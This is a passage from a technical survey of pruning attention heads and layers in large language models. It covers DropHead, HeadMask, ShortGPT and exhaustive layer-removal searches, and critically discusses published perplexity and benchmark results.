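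Sharing keys and values complicates pruning because removing one query head from a group of four still leaves three that need them. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing query heads individually and deleting the shared keys and values only when the whole group has been removed. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) instead removes the keys and values together with all their query heads. This always saves memory, but it can remove an important head because the rest of its group is dispensable.

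Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (*Magnitude Profile Pruning*, 2026) removed individual query heads, without retraining, from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, whose query heads share keys and values, and from the older OPT-6.7B, whose heads don't. One of their scores for ranking heads multiplies each of a head's weights by its gradient and adds up the sizes of the results, much as Michel and colleagues' score does for the head's output. Another needs no data and gives higher values to heads with unusually large weights. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after removing different shares of the heads.

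| Model | Score | 12.5% removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Large weights | 20.4 | 41.4 | 7,227 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient | 93.6 | 13.3 | 54.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Large weights | 22.5 | 121.0 | 1,072 |
| OPT-6.7B | Gradient | 28.5 | not available | not available |
| OPT-6.7B | Large weights | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152.0 |

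For comparison, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 7.71 for the intact Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in the table. Removing even an eighth of the heads therefore seems to have noticeably hurt performance, and removing half destroyed it.

The choice of heads mattered greatly. Dewage and colleagues used a third score, based on the sizes of the weights and their inputs, to remove a different eighth of Llama-3-8B's heads, and perplexity rose to 1,608 instead of 11.1.

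The gradient results for Mistral-7B are odd, because perplexity was much lower after removing 25% of the heads than after removing 12.5%. The procedure removes heads in order of score, so the 25% should include the 12.5%. Either removing the second 12.5% undid most of the damage from removing the first, or one of the figures is unreliable. Dewage and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

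Removing half the heads would shrink models with shared keys and values by only about 8%. Dewage and colleagues set the heads' weights to zero instead of removing them, so the models' speed hardly changed in these tests.

### Heads that contribute little

Some heads in current models add almost nothing for a given input. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU, a set of exam questions. On average, about 12% of the heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The share ranged from 6% in one Qwen2.5 model to 21% in one OLMo-2 model.

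The heads to remove were chosen separately for each input, so a head removed for one question could be active for the next. Permanently removing the same 12% of heads would probably do more damage. In most models, the best guide to which heads to remove was the size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer.

Sok and colleagues looked for heads to remove permanently, focusing on those that give most of their attention to the start-of-text marker, which has no meaning of its own. They suggest that such a head uses the marker as a place to put attention it doesn't need, since its weights must add up to one. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, whose heads share keys and values, removing any one of these heads barely changed the MMLU score. Removing one of the other heads sometimes lowered it, especially in Gemma-3-4B. Sok and colleagues attribute this difference between the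 models to Gemma having fewer heads, 272 compared with more than 1,000 in each of the other two.

In other models, attention to the first token is a less reliable sign that a head can be removed. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used it to choose heads in the four OLMo-2 models, they could zero only 0.4% to 2.1% of the heads before accuracy fell by more than 1%. They could zero 8% to 21% when they chose heads by the size of their output.

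When Sok and colleagues removed many such heads together, the damage depended on the test. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%. Its scores fell much more on tests that require a written solution, from 86.1% to 31.7% on GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and from 75.0% to 54.3% on HumanEval (writing short working programs). An error at any step can spoil a long solution, so a small loss of reliability may matter far more on these tests than on multiple-choice ones. The effect varied widely between models. At the same ratio, Gemma-3-12B's GSM8K score fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%.

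## DropHead, or training with attention heads missing

Michel et al. and Voita et al. had found that a translation model can lose many of its attention heads because its performance depends mostly on a minority of them. Zhou, Ge et al. (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, treated this as a fault in training. A model that relies on a few heads wastes the rest, and it may overfit by tuning those few too closely to each other. DropHead switches off random heads during training so that the model can't depend on any particular one.

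### A switch for each head

In an attention step with H heads, DropHead draws a switch ξ(i) for every head. The switch is 1 if the head stays on for that training step and 0 if it drops out. If h(i) is what head i would add to the residual stream, the attention step adds:

output = (H / Σ ξ(i)) × Σ ξ(i) h(i)

The fraction in front scales up the output to make up for the missing heads. When 12 of 16 heads are kept, the fraction is 16/12, or about 1.33. After training, all the heads stay on and the fraction is 1.

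The dropout rate p must be the probability of dropping a head, so each head stays on with probability 1 − p, although the paper's notation is confusing. Zhou and colleagues draw each head's switch from a Bernoulli(p) distribution, which normally gives a 1 with probability p. Read literally, a rate of 0.2 would keep only a fifth of the heads. However, they define the dropout rate elsewhere as the probability of setting something to zero, and their schedule lowers p to 0 partway through training, which would drop every head if p were the probability of keeping one. At p = 0.2, a layer with 16 heads keeps 12.8 of them on average.

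DropHead rescales the output according to the number of heads that remain. Many other kinds of structured dropout divide by the survival probability, which here would multiply the output by 1.25 at every step, however many heads were missing. When DropHead drops four of 16 heads, it scales up the other twelve by a third. This would leave the sum unchanged if all 16 heads added the same vector, but if their vectors were unrelated, four would be missing and the other twelve would be too strong. The rescaling should therefore push the heads somewhat toward adding similar vectors.

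### A V-shaped schedule

Earlier methods that varied the drop rate usually raised it from zero to limit overfitting late in training. Zhou and colleagues start with a high rate, lower it linearly to zero during the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate increases), and then raise it linearly to its starting value by the end of training. In their text classification experiments, the warm-up was the first tenth of training.

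The early peak is meant to stop a few heads from becoming dominant, which the paper says happens at the very beginning of training. It bases this on a small German-to-English model in which Michel and colleagues tracked head importance, but they write more cautiously that the important heads are determined "early (but not immediately)".

More recent measurements also suggest a slower process. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, trained language models with up to 2 billion parameters and measured how unevenly activity was spread across the heads in each layer. With ordinary attention, the imbalance grew gradually. It rose sharply near the start only in a variant that multiplies each head's output by a learned gate. If translation models behave similarly, the V-shaped schedule drops the fewest heads while the imbalance is still growing.

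### Translation and classification

The main test was English-to-German translation with the large version of the original transformer, at a peak drop rate of 0.2. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with 32 heads per layer instead of 16. Each head was narrower, so the number of parameters stayed the same. The table gives BLEU scores, each the median of five runs.

| Training | 16 heads per layer | 32 heads per layer |
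|---|---|---|
| Without DropHead | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary dropout on attention | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| DropHead, constant rate | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| DropHead, V-shaped schedule | 29.4 | 29.6 |

Dropping whole attention heads helped, while ordinary dropout on the heads gave almost no benefit. The paper's headline gain of 0.9 BLEU is the difference between the best 32-head model and the ordinary 16-head one. Between models with the same number of heads, the gains are 0.7 and 1.2 BLEU. The models with DropHead also differed in using a lower rate of ordinary dropout in their feed-forward steps (0.2 instead of 0.3).

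Extra heads helped only with DropHead. Fan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-branch Attentive Transformer*, saw the same pattern with larger units. They put three sets of attention heads side by side in each layer and averaged their outputs. On German-to-English translation, an ordinary transformer scored 34.95 BLEU. The three-set model scored 34.01 without dropping and 35.44 when each set was dropped 30% of the time.

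Zhou and colleagues also tried drop rates that only rose or only fell. A rate rising from zero gave 29.0 BLEU, while one falling to zero gave 28.7, the same as no DropHead. Both schedules drop about as many heads in total as the V-shaped one, so the timing must matter. If early dominance were the main problem, the falling rate should have helped, because it drops heads mostly in the first half of training. Much of the V-shaped schedule's benefit seems to come from its late rise, which probably limits overfitting, and the short early peak adds to it.

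For whole layers, Elhoushi and colleagues found the opposite order, where a falling rate worked best and a rising rate worked worst. The difference may be because they trained language models, which have less opportunity to overfit.

DropHead also improved text classification, but less when the model had already been trained without it. On seven datasets, scheduled DropHead raised the accuracy of a six-layer transformer trained from scratch by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues used it only while finetuning BERT, the average gain was 0.4 points. They suggest that the gain was smaller because BERT's dominant heads may have formed during its original training, and because BERT was already close to the best known scores. They did not train a BERT with DropHead from the start, which could have separated the two explanations.

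### Removing the dominant head

Any method that reduces overfitting could produce higher scores, so Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether the model relies less on a few heads. In each layer of the trained translation models, they switched off one head at a time and treated the head whose removal lowered BLEU the most as the dominant one. The table gives the average drop in BLEU from removing that head.

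| Model | Encoder heads | Encoder–decoder heads | Decoder heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads, ordinary | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 16 heads, constant DropHead | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 16 heads, scheduled DropHead | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 32 heads, ordinary | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 32 heads, scheduled DropHead | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The damage fell in every comparison. For the heads connecting the decoder to the encoder, it fell by a third with 16 heads and by about 40% with 32. Halving the width of the heads had a much smaller effect in the ordinary models, reducing the damage only from 1.05 to 0.92.

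Picking the worst of 16 measurements exaggerates the drop somewhat, because it also captures chance variation, but this applies to all the models. Averaging over layers is a bigger problem because it hides differences between them. In the model that Michel and colleagues pruned, the last encoder–decoder layer was far more sensitive than the others, so a change in one layer could account for much of the fall from 1.05 to 0.70.

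Zhou and colleagues then removed an increasing share of all the heads, starting with the least important according to Michel and colleagues' gradient score. The model trained with DropHead kept its BLEU score better than the ordinary model, and the model trained with the schedule kept its score best.

These tests matter to anyone who uses ablation to find out what a head does, because the ablation score also depends on how the model was trained. The ordinary and scheduled models have the same design, learned from the same sentences and translate about equally well, but the dominant encoder–decoder heads would appear a third less important when ablated in the scheduled model.

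### Copies or shares

The smaller drop has at least two possible causes. Two heads may duplicate a function, or they may divide it between them. Suppose that losing the function completely lowers BLEU by 1. If one head performs it alone, removing that head lowers BLEU by 1. If two heads each perform all of it, as in the earlier example of duplicated layers, removing either one doesn't change BLEU. If each performs half, removing either one lowers BLEU by 0.5. In all three cases, removing every head involved lowers BLEU by 1.

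Zhou and colleagues write that DropHead makes the model use its heads more effectively, which suggests that the work is divided among more heads. But removing a single head would also do less damage if other heads duplicated it, or if later layers had learned to make up for its absence. Removing heads in pairs would help to separate these cases, because removing two duplicates does more damage than the two single removals added together, while removing two heads that divide the work does the same damage as that sum. Zhou and colleagues did not try this or examine what any head attended to.

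Two similar methods from the same year provide some indirect evidence. In *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced HeadMask, which switched off 18 of a translation model's 144 heads for each batch of training sentences. One version chose the heads at random. The other switched off the 18 heads it calculated to be most important for the batch, so that the less important heads would get more training.

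Both versions spread importance more evenly across the heads. In a Chinese-to-English model, the variance of the importance scores fell from 77.28 to 33.21 with random masking and to 9.13 when the most important heads were masked. But random masking produced better translations on eight of nine test sets, so a more even distribution does not necessarily lead to better translations. Sun and colleagues suggest that always removing the most important heads is too harsh.

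The average importance is more informative. It should have stayed about the same if random masking had only divided the same work more evenly, and fallen if masking had created copies, since each head would then matter less. It fell by 12% to 28% in the four models for which Sun and colleagues report it. In the Chinese-to-English model, the spread relative to the average hardly changed, going from 32% to 29%. This is only weak evidence of copies, because the scores come from gradients, which also shrink when a model fits its data better.

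Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) noticed that many attention heads in speech recognition models attend almost only to the current position. In *Stochastic Attention Head Removal*, they then dropped heads at random during training. On recordings of telephone conversations, the average word error rate over three runs fell from 9.1% to 8.7%, and on a harder set from 18.1% to 17.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the attention weights of every pair of heads within a layer, and found that the heads became more alike when some had been missing during training. They interpret this as a sign that every head was forced to learn the most useful patterns, which would make the heads partial copies of each other. But two heads can attend to the same positions and copy different information from them, so similar weights do not prove that the heads do the same work. These layers had only four heads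 each, so the result may not hold for Zhou and colleagues' models with 16 or 32.

### Later uses

Researchers have since used head dropout mostly where they suspected that part of a model was idle. *Thank you for Attention* (2021), a survey of speech recognition, describes a method called HeadDrop for models in which some heads failed to learn which stretch of sound matches which piece of text. HeadDrop masks some heads at random, which forces the others to learn it. For general use, LayerDrop was an alternative to head dropout. *UniDrop* (2021), which combines several kinds of dropout in one transformer, considers DropHead and HeadMask but adopts LayerDrop.

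In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped half the heads at random while finetuning chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal had depended on a small group of heads, but after this training it weakened much more gradually as heads were removed.

*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) cites DropHead as a precedent for dropping a larger unit. The paper studies language models converted to a form of attention that needs less computation and has two branches. One branch attends precisely to the latest 64 tokens, and the other, called linear attention, keeps a compressed summary of everything earlier. Ablation showed that a converted Mistral-7B did not use the summary. Its average score on six tests was 65.5% with both branches, 65.6%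 without the linear branch, and 34.8% with only the linear branch, which is about the same as with no attention at all.

To correct this, they dropped the precise branch 90% of the time in the first pass through the finetuning data, 75% in the second and 50% after that. The model then did clearly better with both branches than with the precise one alone, so the linear branch had begun to contribute. Dropout had made the model depend on a component it could previously do without. Dropping only one branch pushes the model to use the other, whereas DropHead treats all heads alike.

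Fu and colleagues still found a few heads dominating in Llama-3.1-8B and two other recent language models, but instead of dropping heads, they added a penalty to the training loss for uneven activity among the heads in a layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention, this raised the average score on ten tests from 45.5% to 46.8%. They measured a head's activity by how much of its attention goes to anything other than the first token, which absorbs unneeded attention. A head can be active by this measure and still be easy to replace, so more even activity does not imply that the model would tolerate losing heads.

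## Deleting the deeper layers of large language models

LayerDrop and DropHead train a transformer to tolerate missing layers or attention heads. The open language models that companies released in 2023 were not trained this way, yet early in 2024 two groups found that they could delete a quarter or more of the models' layers with little effect on exam-style tests. Gromov and colleagues studied seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers: three sizes of Llama-2, two of Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-2.

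### Choosing a block by its angle

Gromov and colleagues extended their argument about slow changes in the residual stream from removing one layer to removing n consecutive layers. Removing them should do little harm if the stream changes little between entering and leaving the block. So for each n, they looked for the block of n layers whose input and output were most similar.

They measured likeness by the angle between the two vectors:

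d = (1/π) arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) )

The fraction in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Dividing the angle by π makes the distance run from 0 to 1, with perpendicular vectors at 0.5. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees and a distance of about 0.10. Gromov and colleagues used only the vector at the last token of each text, because only that vector can depend on the whole text, and averaged the distance over 10,000 passages from the web.

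Measuring the block as a whole makes sense because the layers' angles do not simply add up. Eight layers that each turn the stream by 18 degrees could together turn it by about 146 degrees if they all turn it the same way, about 48 degrees if the turns are unrelated, or almost nothing if the turns cancel out.

In most of the models, the smallest distances were among the deeper layers, but blocks that included the last layer had distances at or near the maximum.

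After deleting a block, Gromov and colleagues connected the layers on either side of it and usually trained the model for 5,000 steps on web text to heal it. They used QLoRA, which stores the model's weights at 4-bit precision and trains only small added matrices, so each experiment needed only one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

### Sharp falls in accuracy, slow rises in loss

As they removed more layers, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing.

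| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) | 20% |

Healing raised the scores a little, and the collapse came after a slightly larger share of the layers had been deleted. Healing helped more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where accuracy also held steady and then collapsed. The scores after healing may be slightly too high, because Gromov and colleagues used MMLU accuracy to choose the size of the added matrices for three of the models.

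Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more deletion. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have been trained more for their size, which would leave them fewer spare parameters, or that a deep model can do without more layers. The Qwen models also had patches of high similarity among their early layers, which may have led the method to choose a bad block to delete.

Without healing, the next-token prediction loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of layers removed, with no jump at that point. In Llama-2-70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model with 60% of its layers missing could therefore still predict web text fairly well while doing no better than chance on MMLU questions.

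Part of the contrast comes from how multiple-choice tests are scored. Accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest score, so a model's confidence in the right answer can fall steadily without lowering its accuracy. This explains only why accuracy stays flat at first. The right answer's lead over the other options varies between questions, so if the model failed each question when that lead ran out, accuracy would then decline gradually. Gromov and colleagues do not explain why it falls suddenly instead.

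### Cutting from the end

Since the deeper layers were so similar, Gromov and colleagues also tried a rule that requires no measurement. To remove n layers, they kept the final layer and deleted the n layers just before it. Someone without the hardware to run the full model could still prune it this way.

When the rule was applied to Llama-2-70B without healing, accuracy fell rapidly towards the level of random guessing, and the loss began to climb steeply after only a few deletions. After healing, the results nearly matched those of the angle method. Most of these layers would therefore appear dispensable in a test after healing, although a test straight after the cut would suggest that they were essential.

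Gromov and colleagues infer that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap rather than teaching the model new facts. This is supported by their finding that Llama-2-7B scored best on MMLU when the added matrices had rank 2. Matrices of that rank have under 3 million trainable parameters in total, so they can store little of the knowledge the exam tests.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Scalpel*, applied the same idea more directly by retraining only the two layers next to the gap. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama-2-7B averaged 47.5% accuracy on seven tests after this retraining, compared with 43.2% when they instead trained small matrices added throughout the network. (Elsewhere they report 50.2% for what appears to be the same model.) The comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because the two layers contain 10.5%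 of the model's parameters and the added matrices only 0.29%.

The final layer is a special case. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed it from Llama-2-7B, which raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention step raised perplexity to 7.65, and removing only its feed-forward step raised it to 12.35. They suggest that the last feed-forward step is effectively part of converting the residual stream into token scores, which no other layer can take over.

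### A score for every layer

Men and colleagues did their work at about the same time as Gromov and colleagues, but they scored layers individually. A layer's block influence is one minus the average cosine between its input and its output:

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos( x(l), x(l+1) )

A layer whose cosine averages 0.95 over all the tokens in a sample of text has a block influence of 0.05. ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest scores, whether or not they are adjacent. Men and colleagues prefer the cosine to the ordinary distance between vectors because each step of the model normalises its input, so a vector's direction matters more than its length.

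Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B, without further training, lowered its MMLU score from 55.0% to 54.7% according to the paper's results table, or to 52.2% according to its text. The average over 11 multiple-choice tests fell further, from 58.5% to 53.6%, and performance on arithmetic collapsed.

Removing layers also caused damage that showed in perplexity but not in MMLU scores. In a version of Llama-2-7B compressed to lower precision, removing 5 of 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42, while the MMLU score stayed at 43.17%. When Men and colleagues removed the deepest layers first, instead of choosing layers by their importance scores, the MMLU score again fell little but perplexity rose substantially.

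Block influence proved less reliable on later models. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to prune Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from 2024, and measured average accuracy on eight tests. The model kept 84.0% of its original average with six layers removed, but only 58.6% with eight removed and 62.5% with ten.

Chen and colleagues think the cosine fails because it ignores the size of a layer's change. A layer can make the stream much longer without changing its direction. They therefore combine the cosine with the average size of the change, measured by squared or absolute differences, and weight the two by testing perplexity. With eight layers removed, their method kept 78.1% of the original average.

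With 12 layers removed, the version of the method that uses absolute differences scored 41.2%, and the version that uses squared differences scored 38.8%. After healing, a short finetune, they scored 49.8% and 50.1%. The first version's advantage had disappeared, and the remaining gap is too small to mean much.

*ShortGPT* and *SimDiff* both require running text through the full model. *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy* (2026) describes a method that compares the layers' weight matrices instead, so it needs no sample text and doesn't have to run the model.

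### Importance depends on what else is missing

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a layer's importance changes as other layers are removed, which no ranking of single layers accounts for. In one example, layers 27, 10 and 11 were the least harmful to remove individually, in that order. Removing 27 and 10 gave a perplexity of 15.45, while removing 10 and 11 gave 15.43. The difference is tiny, but even re-testing every layer after the first removal would have missed the better pair, because layer 27 would already be gone.

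Ding and colleagues scored each layer by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. A layer's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it to a set of other layers, averaged over many such sets. A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion possible sets, so they measured a sample and trained a small network to predict the rest. They then removed the layers with the lowest values.

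The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text after removing 9 of 32 layers without healing. SLEB, a 2024 method, removes one layer at a time and measures the pruned model's perplexity before choosing the next layer.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | 82.0 | 2,549.7 |
| SLEB | 27.5 | 63.8 |
| Shapley values | 24.6 | 45.3 |

The newer Llama was harder to prune with every method, but much of its apparent fragility came from which layers were removed. With 12 layers removed, choosing them by Shapley values gave worse results than using SLEB on this text (304.5 against 126.9) but better results on two other collections.

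A Shapley value is still a single number per layer, so it can't show which layers duplicate each other. Suppose that either of two layers can do a job worth 1, and a third layer alone does a job worth 0.6. The first two layers each get a value of 0.5 and the third gets 0.6, so a method that removes the two lowest-scoring layers would remove the first two and lose 1. Removing one of them and the third layer would lose only 0.6.

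### Testing every combination

Nobody knew how far these methods fell short of the best possible choice of layers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, found the best choice by brute force in four newer models. They mostly removed layers in adjacent pairs to limit the number of combinations. Llama-3.1-8B has 16 such pairs, so there are 8,008 ways to remove six of them. In total, they evaluated about 53,000 combinations, with and without repair.

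Their repair is simpler than healing and uses no gradient training. For each gap, they fit one matrix that converts the output of the feed-forward step just before the gap into the closest possible approximation of what the missing layers would have produced. In most models, this matrix can be merged into existing weights, so the pruned model does not grow. The technique comes from ReplaceMe, a 2025 method that chooses one block to remove by the cosine between its input and output, much as Gromov and colleagues did.

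The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at the largest number of removals they tested exhaustively.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact model | Best set without repair | Same set, then repaired | Block chosen by cosine, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
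| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

The best layers to remove depend on whether the gaps will be repaired afterward. When removing four or more pairs without repair, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs, and the best single block had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. With repair, the best set was one block, or one block and one further run. Repairing the set that was best without repair gave a worse result than repairing a set chosen with repair in mind. In Qwen3-14B, it was also worse than leaving the gaps unrepaired.

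Gromov and colleagues had expected removing scattered layers to do more harm than removing a contiguous block, because each gap creates another mismatch. They were roughly right for repaired models but wrong for unrepaired ones.

Neighbouring layers interact. Su and colleagues compared the rise in loss from removing two pairs together with the sum of the rises from removing each pair alone. The joint rise was larger for pairs close together in depth, but the excess almost disappeared when the pairs were more than about ten layers apart. A block contains as many close neighbours as possible, so it is a poor choice for removal without repair. Blocks do well with repair because a single matrix fitted across the whole gap can make up for much of this shared loss.

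A few layers don't fit this pattern. In each model, removing any one of three to five pairs, usually the earliest, more than doubled perplexity, and every best set kept these pairs.

Su and colleagues tested several explanations for the interaction between neighbours. The interaction remained when they replaced each missing pair with its average contribution, so the mismatch in the stream is not the main cause. They also ruled out that later layers restore what a missing pair would have added. The only explanation with some support was that nearby layers compute similar things. This similarity helped to predict the interaction in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only weakly in Qwen3-14B and not in Gemma-3-4B. LayerDrop should encourage neighbouring layers to partly duplicate each other, but the models where this explanation holds appear to have developed such duplication without layer dropout.

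In the exhaustive results, removing the four pairs with the smallest individual effects gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. SLEB's step-by-step search found the best set in 13 of 20 cases. Earlier in 2026, by contrast, Minkyu Kim and colleagues had concluded that searching combinations of layers gains little over scoring layers one at a time.

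The text samples used to choose and test the layers were small, at about 4,000 tokens each. In 4 of 17 cases, the best set of layers on the first sample was not the best on the second, so the general pattern is more reliable than any particular list of layers.

For larger cuts, Su and colleagues used a step-by-step search that repairs each candidate before measuring it. With 8 of 32 layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, this method gave a perplexity of 22.6, compared with 40.4 for ReplaceMe. After 200 steps of finetuning on web text, the gap narrowed, with perplexities of 21.3 and 29.2. Gromov and colleagues finetuned their pruned models for far longer and found almost no difference between their two ways of choosing layers, so how the layers are chosen probably matters less the more training follows.

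### Keeping perplexity or keeping exam scores

Deleting layers chosen to preserve perplexity can severely lower a model's MMLU score. Su and colleagues ran their search once to minimise perplexity and once to do well on 285 MMLU practice questions, then tested the models on other MMLU questions. All the models in the table include the linear repair.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact model | Chosen for perplexity | Chosen by ShortGPT | Chosen for MMLU |
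|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 of 28 | 63.5% | 25.1% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 of 34 | 60.6% | 25.4% | 24.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 68.4% | 27.0% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 of 40 | 80.8% | 24.7% | 68.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 of 40 | 80.8% | 24.0% | 24.6% | 53.3% |

Removing the eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B that ShortGPT selected left the MMLU score almost intact and gave a perplexity of 39.4. Removing eight layers chosen to keep perplexity low gave a perplexity of 22.6 but reduced the MMLU score to little better than guessing. The perplexity search removed middle layers, which matter for MMLU but have little effect on predicting Wikipedia text, so whether they count as redundant depends on the test.

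Scores near 25% can also have different causes. The models chosen for perplexity still put most of their probability on the four answer letters and varied their answers, so they seemed able to follow the format but had lost the ability to pick the right option. But when ReplaceMe removed a block of ten layers from Qwen3-14B, the model put only 6% of its probability on the letters and answered A to 80% of the questions. Such a failure affects nearly every question at once, which might explain why accuracy collapsed so suddenly in the 2024 experiments, although Gromov and colleagues did not report how their models answered.

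Results for the same method on the same model can also differ. Lu and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B kept 36% of its MMLU score when ShortGPT removed a quarter of its layers, which left it scoring about as well as guessing. In Su and colleagues' experiment, it kept 98%. Su and colleagues' linear repair may explain part of the gap, and so may the text used to score the layers.

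The 2024 thresholds come from models that are now several generations old, and they do not carry over to newer ones. With about a quarter of their layers removed, the newer models in the table lost anywhere from almost none to nearly half of their MMLU score, even with the best of the three methods for choosing layers. With 37.5% removed, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B scored within three points of guessing with all three methods. These models had only a linear repair, so longer healing might have preserved more of their scores. Large models still seem to tolerate more removal, since Lu and colleagues removed 30% of the layers of Llama-3-70B, retrained the two layers beside the gap, and kept 98% of its MMLU score.

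The most recent model that Su and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B, has 64 layers, three-quarters of which use linear attention. Using ReplaceMe's cosine criterion to remove 16 layers, which targeted the first layers of this model, lowered its MMLU score from 83.5% to 24.1%. A search guided by practice questions from five commonsense tests removed a different 16 layers and left the MMLU score at 57.6%. The average score on the commonsense tests fell only from 72.8% to 66.8%, and this pruned model ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original.

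## What the deeper layers contribute

A language model can lose a quarter of its layers and keep most of its score on multiple-choice tests, yet become much worse at writing out solutions to maths problems. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines what such models lose and how much further training can restore. Other researchers measured what each layer does in intact models and found that the layers in the second half build little on one another, which at first sight suggests that the model hardly needs them.

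### What healing restores

Shrestha and colleagues removed about 25% of the layers from four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They usually either chose the layers by block influence, the cosine score that Men and colleagues introduced, or cut them from the end. For Qwen, they got better results by repeatedly cutting the layer whose removal did the least harm.

To heal a pruned model, they finetuned it on the original model's answers to a large set of prompts. This usually worked better than finetuning on the answers that came with the prompts. For each model, the table gives the share of the original score kept by the version that did best on the generative tests. The multiple-choice column averages seven tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ require short working programs, and XSUM requires summaries of news articles.

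| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Generative average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 58.1% | 32.5% | 37.4% | 82.2% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 42.1% | 52.6% | 87.5% | 9.5% | 47.9% |

These percentages exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of test. Guessing earns 25% or 50% on a multiple-choice question and practically nothing on a maths problem, so guessing every answer would still get about half of the unpruned Llama's multiple-choice score. The pruned Llama kept roughly three-quarters of the part of that score above guessing, compared with 63.4% of its score on the generative tests. That gap is less than half as large as the one between the raw percentages.

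The generative average is also a rough measure, because the XSUM scores vary widely. With the same prompts used for healing, Llama kept 75% of its XSUM score when layers were selected for removal by block influence, but only 3% when they were removed from the end.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried healing the pruned models for a single test, GSM8K. They trained all the weights of each pruned model on solutions generated by its original model, eight for every GSM8K training problem. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

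Higher scores are possible. Llama had reached 60.1% on GSM8K after the general healing in the table, which trained only small added matrices. A Mistral with seven layers removed instead of eight reached about 18% after general healing. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K then raised this to 28.5%, but the score fell sharply when training went on too long. The result depends heavily on the training recipe, and Shrestha and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that recovery is impossible.

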